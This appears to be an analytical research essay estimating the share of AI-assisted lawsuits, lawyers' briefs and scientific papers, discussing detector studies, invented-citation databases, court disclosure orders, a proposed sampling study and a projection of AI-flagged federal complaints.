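The Stanford researchers used the filings with invented citations to calibrate their detectors. They then estimated the share of new complaints that were more similar to those filings than to filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimate rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt-collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026)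 reports that the increase was steepest among self-represented litigants.

A third is well above the 18% for federal courts, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. If Pangram detects only half of AI-assisted complaints, the true federal share would be about 36%. The courts, cases and months also differ. A weakness of the Stanford method is that people who file invented citations are careless users of AI, and careful users' text may look different. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative.

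Researchers could narrow the federal range without collecting new cases by testing Pangram's sensitivity on AI-assisted versions of a few hundred complaints from before 2022. If half of the complaints came from lawyers and half from self-represented plaintiffs, running Pangram on the originals would also give a false-positive rate for each group.

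## Briefs written by lawyers

No study seems to have measured how much AI text lawyers put in their briefs and motions. The nearest measurements are of complaints, only some of which lawyers wrote. Surveys, court decisions about invented citations, docket records and disclosure orders provide indirect evidence. They leave little doubt that many lawyers draft filings with AI, but they can't show what share of briefs is AI-assisted.

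### What lawyers say in surveys

Most lawyers probably use AI for something at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 industry report by the software company 8am, in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools on the job. It also cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Summer associates are law students in temporary jobs at law firms. They are younger than most lawyers and don't sign briefs.

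Using AI at work includes much more than drafting filings. A lawyer can truthfully answer "yes" to a survey question about it after using AI only to summarise a deposition or write an email to a client. Suppose 80% of litigators use AI at work, half of those use it to write parts of briefs, and they do so in 40% of the briefs they file. If all litigators file equally often and work alone, 16% of briefs are AI-assisted, far below the 80% that the survey would report for AI use at work.

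Surveys of firms are an even less direct measure of how many briefs are AI-assisted. In early 2024, 41 of 100 large firms told the magazine *The American Lawyer* that they used generative AI in their daily business, according to The Marshall Project (2024). A firm with a thousand lawyers could have reported this even if only one department had started using it.

Several of the companies that survey lawyers about AI also sell it to them. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service with its own AI tools. Clio and 8am sell software for running a law firm, and Bloomberg Law promotes its AI drafting tools in *How AI can help lawyers write legal documents more efficiently*. A company that surveys its own customers will hear mostly from people comfortable with software, and a high adoption figure helps its marketing. The American Bar Association also surveys lawyers, but it is a professional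 body and has less to gain from a high figure.

A survey could better estimate the share of briefs written with AI assistance by asking each lawyer about the last brief they filed, with separate questions on research, editing and drafting. The answers of a lawyer who files 50 briefs a year should count 50 times as much as those of a lawyer who files one. Even so, the lawyer who signs a brief may not know which AI tools a junior colleague used.

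### Filings with invented citations

Some lawyers reveal that they used AI by citing court decisions that don't exist. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of similar incidents since April 2025. It contained 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

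Most of these cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on October 12, when it had 2,184 entries, and found that 1,492 were from the United States. Of those, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

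*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies over 1,000 filings with invented citations. That total merges Charlotin's data with the paper's own, so it doesn't independently confirm his count.

Neither count can be turned into a share of briefs. The number of entries depends on four quantities:

entries = N × π × e × d

Here N is the number of briefs lawyers file, π is the share that are AI-assisted, e is the chance that an AI-assisted brief still contains an invented citation when filed, and d is the chance that someone notices the citation, a judge writes about it, and the decision reaches the database.

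Suppose American lawyers filed a million briefs in the period that produced the 361 entries. If e is 1% and d is 10%, about 36% of the briefs were AI-assisted. If e is 5% and d is 50%, only about 1.4% were. Nobody has measured either probability, so the entries are consistent with either share.

Dividing the database's entries by the number of court cases doesn't show what share of briefs are AI-assisted. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which is about one incident per 42,000 cases. But many cases end before anyone files a brief, and the 955 include only the errors that somebody caught. Charlotin says the database does not track all AI use in court filings, or even all fake citations.

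The chance of an invented citation also varies by model. Liu and her colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

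If a brief has 20 citations and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one invented citation is 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. If lawyers switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and didn't check the citations, the number of briefs with invented citations could more than triple, even if the number of lawyers using AI stayed the same.

The count has been falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Liu and her colleagues, which ended with a model from 2025.

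Part of the decline will disappear as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier quarters. Even a real decline could happen while AI use rises, because better models make fewer of the mistakes the database records.

The earlier increase is also hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) noted that the total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. It argued that better searching couldn't explain the rise, because it would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument is reasonable, and Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found a sevenfold increase in its own analysis of court opinions.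 But judges and opposing lawyers had also become more suspicious, and a search for old cases can't find errors that nobody noticed at the time.

Some AI errors are harder to spot than a nonexistent case, because finding them requires reading the cited case, not just checking that it exists. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes another court's decision about a lawyer named Howe, whose AI-assisted appeal briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations.

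A brief can also contain AI text without any false citations. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), the litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer describe receiving a brief whose case law was sound but which relied on a declaration that didn't exist. Another opponent's filings cited authorities taken from Swick and Ganer's own briefs but drew the opposite conclusions. Swick and Ganer inferred the use of AI from these errors and don't report that anyone admitted it. Their examples also involve careless lawyers, and someone who checks an AI draft thoroughly would leave even fewer signs.

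### Which lawyers get caught

Small firms account for most of the known incidents. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms with two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%.

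Small firms' 90% share of those caught doesn't show that they use AI more than other firms. If they also file 90% of all briefs, they are caught at the same rate as other firms. If they file 60%, their rate is six times as high. Pfefferkorn had no figures on who files briefs, so she couldn't compare the rates.

Even if solo lawyers filed fake citations at a higher rate than large firms, the cause could be less checking rather than more AI use. A large firm can have a junior lawyer look up every citation in a paid database, while a solo lawyer may have to do it the night before a deadline. If both used the same chatbot, a fake case might reach a judge only in the solo lawyer's brief.

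The records also often omit which tool a lawyer used. Courts identified a tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill AI's larger set, 117 of 587 entries list a tool. About 57 of these list ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

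### More activity in lawyers' cases

If AI makes motions easier to write, lawyers may file more of them. Shah and Levy looked for this in the dockets of 54 of the 94 federal district courts. Before ChatGPT, cases in which the parties had lawyers averaged 18.2 docket entries in their first 180 days. In the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 22.5, an increase of 23%. The number of such cases stayed about the same, so the extra entries came from more activity within each case.

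A single extra motion per case would account for nearly all of the 4.3 additional entries, because a motion usually leads to an opposition, a reply and an order, each with its own docket entry.

Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers' use of language models could explain the rise. They add that AI can have this effect without drafting any filings, because lawyers who use it to save time on other tasks may write more motions themselves. Other changes could produce the same pattern, such as more scheduling orders from judges or a different mix of cases. The docket data have a gap in late 2024 that mainly affects cases with lawyers, which makes it harder to see when the rise began.

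The number of docket entries can't provide a lower bound on AI use either, because it wouldn't change if every lawyer had a chatbot polish every brief but filed no more briefs than before. Counting only motions and briefs, and measuring their length, would be a better test of whether lawyers are writing more, but it still wouldn't show who or what wrote the text.

### Orders to disclose or certify AI use

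Many courts have responded to invented citations by making rules about AI. In June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's list, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 145 entries that required disclosure, verification or both, and five that prohibited AI. The entries come from state and federal courts and include rulings in individual cases, so 145 isn't the number of courts with such a rule.

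Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, but they cite no source. If they mean district-wide rules, at least 48 of the 94 districts would have to have one. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* reports that requirements vary and that many courts have no specific ones. According to Vaquill AI, the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region and declined to adopt it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes the standing order in the Southern District of Texas as cautioning people to check AI output.

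The claim could still be true in the weaker sense that most districts have at least one judge with such an order. But many of the orders apply only to the issuing judge's cases, so most lawyers in those districts might never have to certify anything. The claim shouldn't be used to estimate how many lawyers must disclose AI use until someone classifies the orders by court and judge.

The orders also ask for different things, and some would produce no countable answers.

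| Court or judge | What the filer must do | What a count of the answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Broderick, federal court in Manhattan | Disclose AI use in preparing a document, and certify review of any parts that AI drafted | Declared use, with drafting separate |
| Judge Vaden, US Court of International Trade | Name the tool and say where in the filing it drafted text | Declared drafting, by tool and passage |
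| Federal Court of Canada | Declare AI-created content in the whole document or in particular paragraphs | Declared use, by document and paragraph |
| Model rule for New York judges | Review AI output, with the act of filing serving as certification | Nothing |

Judge Broderick requires no certification for research (Greenberg Traurig, *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*, 2025). Judge Vaden's order makes filers certify, among other things, that they haven't disclosed confidential information through an AI tool (Ballard Spahr, 2024). Under the New York rule discussed in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), anyone who files a document automatically certifies it, so the docket contains no separate statement.

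Nobody seems to have tallied the answers in American courts. The closest thing to a tally comes from Canada, where the Federal Court has required declarations under a notice it last updated in May 2024. The Federal Court of Canada (2024) says the declaration exists only to notify the court and the other parties. Chief Justice Paul Crampton promised that judges wouldn't hold a declaration against anyone. Compliance has nevertheless been "almost non-existent", according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*.

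Crampton told the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National, in *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, that he wants the declarations partly so that the other side knows to check the citations. This gives lawyers a reason not to make one. The court received more than 24,000 immigration filings in 2024, so a handful of declarations would be a tiny share. As with scientific journals, that share doesn't measure how common AI use is.

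### Why briefs are hard to measure

A detector's results on a large set of briefs would be harder to interpret than its results on complaints or papers, because much of a brief isn't the lawyer's own writing. Briefs quote statutes and decisions, often at length, and repeat standard formulas such as the test for granting summary judgment.

Suppose a brief has 7,000 words, of which 2,000 are quotations and 1,500 are standard language. If a model drafted 1,400 of the remaining 3,500 words, it wrote 20% of the whole brief but 40% of the newly written text. If the quotations are scattered among the model's sentences, a detector that reads a few hundred words at a time may not find any passage that consistently looks AI-written.

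Lawyers also reuse their own work. A firm might use a model to draft a section on jurisdiction in 2024, then paste that section into 50 briefs over the next two years. Under the broad definition, all 50 are AI-assisted, but the 50 flags would reflect only one decision to use AI. Conversely, a brief made mostly of passages from 2019 will look human-written even if a chatbot wrote its new argument.

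Several people may work on a single brief. For example, an associate may draft it, a partner rewrite it, a local firm adapt it to the court's rules and the client ask for changes. Each additional person makes it more likely that someone used AI, but each rewrite can also make that use harder to detect. Large firms probably rewrite their briefs more times, so a detector could miss more of their AI-assisted briefs and make them appear to use AI less than solo lawyers do.

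Most published tests of detectors use text from general chatbots. A legal product may run on the same kind of model but add its own instructions, retrieve passages from cases and fill in a template. Detectors' sensitivity already varies greatly between ordinary models, so a result for ChatGPT may not hold for a legal product such as CoCounsel.

Word counts avoid some of these problems, but they need a list of marker words suited to legal writing. The lists in use come mainly from scientific papers, and some of their words may be normal in legal argument. Researchers would have to compare old briefs with AI-written versions of the same briefs to find out which words become more common.

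### How to measure them

The study should begin with dockets to avoid the bias of an upload archive like RECAP. Federal courts are the practical place to start. As Hicks notes, PACER holds their filings in one place, while most state filings are scattered, although the free archive CourtListener plans to add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

Researchers could draw federal civil cases at random, list every brief that a lawyer filed in each case, and pick one per case. They would need to weight each brief they picked by the number of briefs in its case. Otherwise, a brief from a case with 30 briefs would count the same as the only brief in another case, and the result would under-represent long, heavily contested lawsuits.

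Next, the researchers would look up the size of the firm that filed each brief. Pfefferkorn did this with firms' websites and industry directories, and they could use her size bands. The random draw would also show what share of all briefs firms in each band file, the denominator missing from her 90% figure. To compare the bands, researchers could keep drawing until they had 400 recent briefs from each of the five.

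Each of those firms should also supply briefs from before November 2022 to measure false positives. These should come from the same firms because a house style or template might trigger a detector. If the detector flagged none of 400 old briefs in a band, the false-positive rate for that band would probably be below about 0.75%. For firms founded since November 2022, researchers could use briefs the same lawyers wrote at their previous firms.

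The 2,000 recent and 2,000 old briefs would cost about $10,000 from PACER at the 2026 price if each is 25 pages, or less if some are already in the free archive. Looking up firms and sorting docket entries would probably cost more than the documents.

Researchers would then remove captions, tables of contents, citations, signature blocks and quotations from old and new briefs in the same way. A program could find reused passages by comparing each brief with the firm's earlier filings and marking long runs of identical words. The study should report one result for all the remaining text and another for the new text alone, so that readers can distinguish current AI use from passages carried over from earlier work.

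Liu and colleagues have shown that much of this processing is feasible. For their benchmark, they collected 245 briefs filed in 13 federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, converted the PDFs to text and divided them into 5,648 segments. Those briefs could also form part of the baseline for appeals, but not for trial courts, where briefs tend to be shorter and more repetitive.

Measuring sensitivity would take the most work. Researchers could outline 200 old briefs, keeping the authorities, and have several AI tools, including the main legal products, ChatGPT and Claude, draft new briefs from the outlines. They should also have the tools polish the original briefs without redrafting them. Practising lawyers would then revise the results as they would before filing. Scanning the briefs before and after these revisions would show how much ordinary legal editing reduces detection.

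Hicks describes how the legal AI company Harvey used federal cases from RECAP to assess AI-written briefs, so realistic drafting tasks can be built from public records. In the proposed study, someone other than the vendors should choose the tasks and run the tools.

Without a sensitivity test, even a result of zero would be ambiguous. Atkinson and O'Bryan found that by 2026 Pangram flagged an average of 10% of the text in essays from *Military Review*, a US Army journal, but detected no sign of AI in *Federal Register* documents. Officials may have written those documents without AI, or Pangram may miss AI text in legal prose.

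Real briefs with known AI use would provide a second test. These could include lawyers' filings with invented citations, similar to the filings used in the Stanford study of state courts. Disclosures under orders like Judge Vaden's could be more useful because they identify the tool and the passages it drafted. A researcher could check whether a detector flags those passages and no others.

If a detector flagged 20% of 400 briefs from firms in one size band, the margin of error would be about four percentage points before any correction for missed documents. It would be wider if several briefs came from the same firm, since colleagues share tools and templates. Each band therefore needs its own sensitivity estimate and as many different firms as possible. Few firms have more than 1,000 lawyers, so one firm's decision to buy an AI product could visibly change the result for that band.

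A sample of 2,000 briefs would average about 21 for each of the 94 district courts, too few to rank them. It could support a comparison between larger groups, such as courts with and without district-wide disclosure rules. Where judges require disclosure, researchers should also record whether each sampled brief discloses AI use. Comparing the number that do with the corrected detector count would show roughly what share of AI-assisted briefs lawyers declare.

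## What raises or lowers the share, and how to project it

Scientists use language models largely to get help with English and write papers faster, while many litigants use them because they can't afford a lawyer. Stigma, fines and limits on submissions discourage AI use, but most of them seem to lead people to hide it more than reduce it. A simple projection is that Pangram will flag between 29% and 42% of federal complaints in 2027, and the higher figure looks better supported. The share of biomedical papers with some AI assistance has little room left to rise, so the open question there is how much of each paper a model writes.

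### Help with English

A chatbot can translate a draft or smooth its English in minutes, and a professional editor would charge for the same work. Authors who write in a second language gain the most from this, and they use models far more than other authors. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted biomedical papers from 2025 by the first author's country and found signs of model use in 37% of papers from seven mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from everywhere else. South Korea had the highest share, at 85%, followed by China (82%) and Taiwan (80%). The UK had the lowest, at 28%.

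The vocabulary of the papers changed as this explanation predicts. Before 2023, papers from non-English-speaking countries contained marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking ones, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. The British figure may be somewhat too low, because the researchers used one word list for all countries, and fluent authors who have a model fix a few sentences may pick up few marker words.

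The difference is smaller when researchers count sentences. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, applied a mixture model to over two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 4% to 20% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in the others. They describe this as growth of about 400% and 183%, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because the starting figures date from before ChatGPT and must be mostly measurement error. Subtracting the starting figures leaves rises of 16 and 11 points. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, the researchers estimate that the share rose 2 points more on average in non-English-speaking countries.

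Among countries where English is a second language, the estimated share also tended to rise more where adults are less proficient in English (rank correlation −0.65). It rose from 5% to 8% in the Netherlands, which ranks first for proficiency, and from 4% to 14% in China, which ranks 91st.

### Seniority, institutions and pressure to publish

Liu and colleagues also found that AI text increased more at universities outside the world's top 100 than at those inside it. Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a project, AI text increased more in papers by junior scientists and by those with fewer publications or citations. Among first authors, who usually write the draft, language mattered more than status. In non-English-speaking countries, the increases for junior and senior first authors differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

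The researchers suggest that junior scientists face more pressure to "publish or perish". That pressure would encourage them to use AI for drafting as well as polishing, because a scientist who needs three papers for a promotion saves more time by having a model write paragraphs than correct them. The evidence for pressure is indirect, though. Junior scientists are also younger and less able to pay an editor, and elite universities often provide writing support. Familiarity with AI also plays a part, since authors who had already published on it increased their use by an extra 1.2 points.

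### Authors who write more papers

Scientists who use models appear to write many more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first preprint whose abstract looked model-written, then compared the scientist's output before and after that date with that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, and 59.8% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities.

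The increase was largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two servers. For scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. This fits the idea that models save the most time for people who find it hard to write in English.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the increases. Scientists can only become "adopters" in their data by posting a paper, so recorded adoption tends to coincide with a productive period. Prolific scientists also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of abstracts, someone with one paper has a 2% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and someone with ten has an 18% chance. Early adopters may also have been about to write more anyway. Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters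 removes some of these problems but not all, because nobody assigned the tool at random.

Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link in published biomedical papers. Scientists with the largest increases in AI use published slightly more than others, while average output was falling. Preprints appear sooner than journal papers, which may account for part of the difference.

If the gain in output is real, it raises the share of AI-assisted papers even when no more scientists adopt AI. Suppose all scientists wrote the same number of papers before AI, and half of them now use a model for everything they write. If those users now write 36% more papers, 58% of all papers are AI-assisted. If they write 60% more, the share is 62%.

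### Models that write whole manuscripts

A model can now produce the research as well as the prose. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6 and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

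When a company releases fully generated manuscripts in bulk, the share of papers that are fully generated rises much faster than the share with any AI assistance. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers, of which 60% are AI-assisted and none are fully generated. Adding 1,000 generated manuscripts raises the share with any assistance only to 64%, but it raises the fully generated share from zero to 9%. Researchers therefore need to say whether their population includes bulk releases.

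Submission limits can slow this down. arXiv accepts at most two new submissions per author each calendar month, so one author would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. Liu and colleagues mention that the US National Institutes of Health now also limits each investigator to six grant applications a year, after reports of AI-generated proposals.

A limit on how many papers each person can post to a server can lower the share of AI-assisted papers without changing how anybody writes. Suppose 500 scientists who don't use AI and 450 who do each post one paper a month, while another 50 AI users each post four. AI-assisted papers make up 57% of the total. If the server allows each person only two papers a month, the share falls to 52%. The 50 prolific authors still use AI for every paper, and they may post the rest elsewhere.

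### Lawyers' fees, legal software and busier opponents

For people with a legal claim and little money, a chatbot drafts the whole complaint in place of a lawyer. This is much heavier use of AI than a scientist's grammar check. The drafting costs almost nothing, but they still have to pay the $405 federal filing fee, which Shah and Levy say is about double the median fee in state courts.

Being without a lawyer is clearly associated with more AI use, and the best evidence comes from the Stanford study of state courts. In Santa Clara County, the share of self-represented litigants' complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. About a third of lawyers' complaints had such signs in 2026. The two groups also bring different kinds of cases, which may explain part of the gap.

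Law firms that defend employers and landlords report facing more opponents without lawyers. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites one firm's count of a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in 2025. Another firm counted a 69% rise in Fair Housing Act suits over the first nine months of that year.

Lawyers increasingly get AI with software they already use. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* quotes Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, who says AI tools are being "forced" into almost all of that software. A lawyer may then accept a suggested sentence without deciding to use AI. This should mostly increase light AI editing, which detectors often miss. Patrice expects that rules requiring lawyers to label AI-assisted work will become useless because they would have to label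 everything.

Lawyers have another reason to use a model when their opponents file more. Kristin White, who defends employers, told Strom that cases against self-represented plaintiffs cost about 10% to 15% more than typical employment claims. Minh Vu, who defends disability cases, said her team was getting responses to its filings within an hour. Both lawyers were describing their own cases, and White only suspects that most of her opponents used AI.

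Court records show more activity on both sides. In Shah and Levy's data, docket entries per case in the first 180 days had risen 38% in self-represented cases by the second quarter of 2025, a larger rise than in lawyers' cases. This rise was almost entirely in simpler types of cases, where entries per case went from 16.4 to 24.3, compared with 19.0 to 19.2 in complex cases. Shah and Levy warn of an "arms race", but the data don't show that one side was reacting to the other, because both increased their activity at the same time. Any such race would mainly affect motions and briefs, since a case usually has only one opening complaint.

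### Fines and bans

Judges have punished lawyers more and more severely for citing cases that a model invented. Michigan Public reports that two lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, had to pay $3,000 each in 2025. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Liu and colleagues note in their study of invented citations that courts raised the penalties because milder ones had not deterred people, and that judges apply them unevenly.

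People without lawyers face less risk. Strom found that at least 24 in the United States had been fined over AI use by March 2026, more than half of them since December. The largest penalty was over $66,000 in legal fees, against a man who kept citing fake cases after apologising for them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on litigants without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts over a dozen employment plaintiffs whom judges had recently warned or sanctioned.

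The chance of being fined is therefore very small. Self-represented parties accounted for 41,490 federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. If they used AI in a quarter of those cases, that is about 10,400 cases. Even if all 24 fines had come from those 10,400, the chance would have been about one in 430.

Fines may still change behaviour, but they punish people for not checking what a model wrote, so a lawyer who looks up every citation can keep using the same model. If the fines work, the number of fake citations should fall while the share of AI-assisted briefs stays the same. The number of known incidents fell during 2026, but better models could also explain that.

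A court can go further and bar someone from filing without a lawyer. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that a Florida appeals court did this to a former lawyer convicted of fraud, after he allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. Such an order reduces the number of AI-assisted filings, but only from one litigant in one case.

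arXiv adopted a similar penalty for scientists in 2026. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as its scientific director put it to CERN Courier (2026). Invented references count, and so do notes that the model left in the text. A section chair must confirm each suspension, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that arXiv's staff can police so many papers.

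Fake references can be evidence of AI use, but few papers contain them. The Next Web cites research that found at least one in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate rose tenfold but is still less than 0.4% of papers. If all those authors stopped using AI, the share of AI-assisted papers would barely change.

### Stigma, confidentiality and suspicion of polished prose

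Some authors hide their use of AI because they expect others to think less of them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that a bare statement of AI use may lead readers to judge the researcher before they can see how carefully the output was checked. Gray sees signs that some authors are concealing their use, and the decline of the best-known marker words, such as "delve", is consistent with that. Deleting these words from a model's text makes AI use less visible without reducing it.

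Stigma probably prevents some AI drafting, because academics accept it less readily than AI editing. If so, stigma would lower the amount of AI-written text more than the number of AI-assisted papers. The stigma may also be weakening. Gray cites a search of the Web of Science database that found 1,221 papers with a visible disclosure of AI use in August 2024 and 4,647 a year later, although growing use could account for much of the increase.

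Confidentiality seems to affect which tool people use more than whether they use one. A lawyer who pastes a client's documents into a public chatbot may breach a duty to the client. Shah and Levy note that the profession's norms may discourage lawyers from using consumer chatbots, but that many startups now sell AI tools to law firms.

Editors may also become suspicious of polished prose. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of the writing in preprints, based on sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference.

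The result does not show that reviewers recognised AI text and penalised it, because authors with weak results may rely more heavily on a model. Either way, this kind of selection lowers the share of heavily AI-written papers among published papers but does not change the share among submissions. Authors could also respond by asking the model for plainer sentences.

### Whether rules reduce use

The largest study of a rule's effect is He and Bu's comparison of journals with and without an AI policy. It found that AI text grew about equally in both groups, and three other detection methods confirmed this. But almost none of the policies banned AI writing, so the study provides little evidence about bans. The method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so it would have missed any shift from one to the other that a rule caused.

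Other evidence is no stronger. AI writing in NeurIPS position papers rose sharply despite the new rule against it, but it might have risen even more without the rule. Kusumegi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy whose title says that ChatGPT "is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited". But scientists in those countries may need more help with English, so the title alone doesn't show that prohibition fails.

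Researchers could run a better test using the nearly 800 of He and Bu's journals that introduced a disclosure rule between January and October 2025. They could find the date of each rule and compare submissions just before and after it with submissions to journals whose policies didn't change in those months. They should scan submissions instead of published papers, because a paper published after the rule may have been written before it. They should also report light editing and drafting separately, and count declarations of AI use, because a rule could increase disclosure without reducing use.

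### A projection for federal complaints

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The simplest version of this curve becomes a straight line if each share is converted to log-odds. If p is the share, then

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

For example, a share of 18% has odds of 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about −1.52. The table applies this conversion to the share of complaints that Pangram flagged in Shah and Levy's samples.

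| Complaints from | Flagged | Log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0% | −4.60 | – |
| 2024 | 3.5% | −3.32 | 1.28 |
| 2025 | 10.5% | −2.14 | 1.17 |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% | −1.52 | 0.63 |

The projected share is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the last log-odds plus an assumed increase. Repeating the most recent increase gives L = −1.52 + 0.63 = −0.89, or a share of about 29% in 2027. Repeating the increase from 2024 to 2025 gives about 42%.

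Growth may appear to have slowed mostly because the 2026 complaints date from the first months of the year. If their average date was mid-February, the last increase took only about seven and a half months after the middle of 2025, a pace of 1.0 a year, which is not far below the earlier ones. At that pace, the share would already have reached 29% around October 2026 and would be about 47% by the middle of 2027.

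Each sample has only 200 complaints, so sampling error alone means the 29% could be anywhere from 15% to 49%, and the 42% anywhere from 22% to 65%. These ranges are too wide to show whether growth has slowed.

The Santa Clara figures somewhat support the faster pace. The share rose from 19% to 72% in two years, an increase of 1.2 a year in log-odds. But the figures cover only self-represented litigants in one county, and the researchers used a different method.

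### What could break the projection

The calculation assumes that the flagged share could eventually reach 100%, but no detector flags every assisted complaint. If Pangram flags 60% of them, the flagged share can never go much above 60%. Fitting the curve to that ceiling lowers the two projections from 29% and 42% to 28% and 36%. The ceiling makes a bigger difference the further ahead the projection goes.

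Pangram could also become less sensitive to AI text. KQED reports that the Stanford researchers expect such text to become harder to detect "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style". Suppose 30% of complaints in early 2026 were AI-assisted and Pangram caught 60% of them, which gives the observed 18%. If the true share rises to 42% but Pangram catches only 40% of those complaints, it will flag 17%, and AI use will seem to have stopped growing. Georgetown Law's objections to Pangram matter less for the trend than for the level in any one year, but only if the detector's error rates stay constant.

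The overall share could rise if self-represented litigants filed a larger proportion of complaints. In Santa Clara, signs of AI appear in 72% of their complaints and 33% of lawyers'. At those rates, if self-represented litigants went from filing 17% of complaints to 25%, the overall share would rise by about three points, even if neither group changed its habits.

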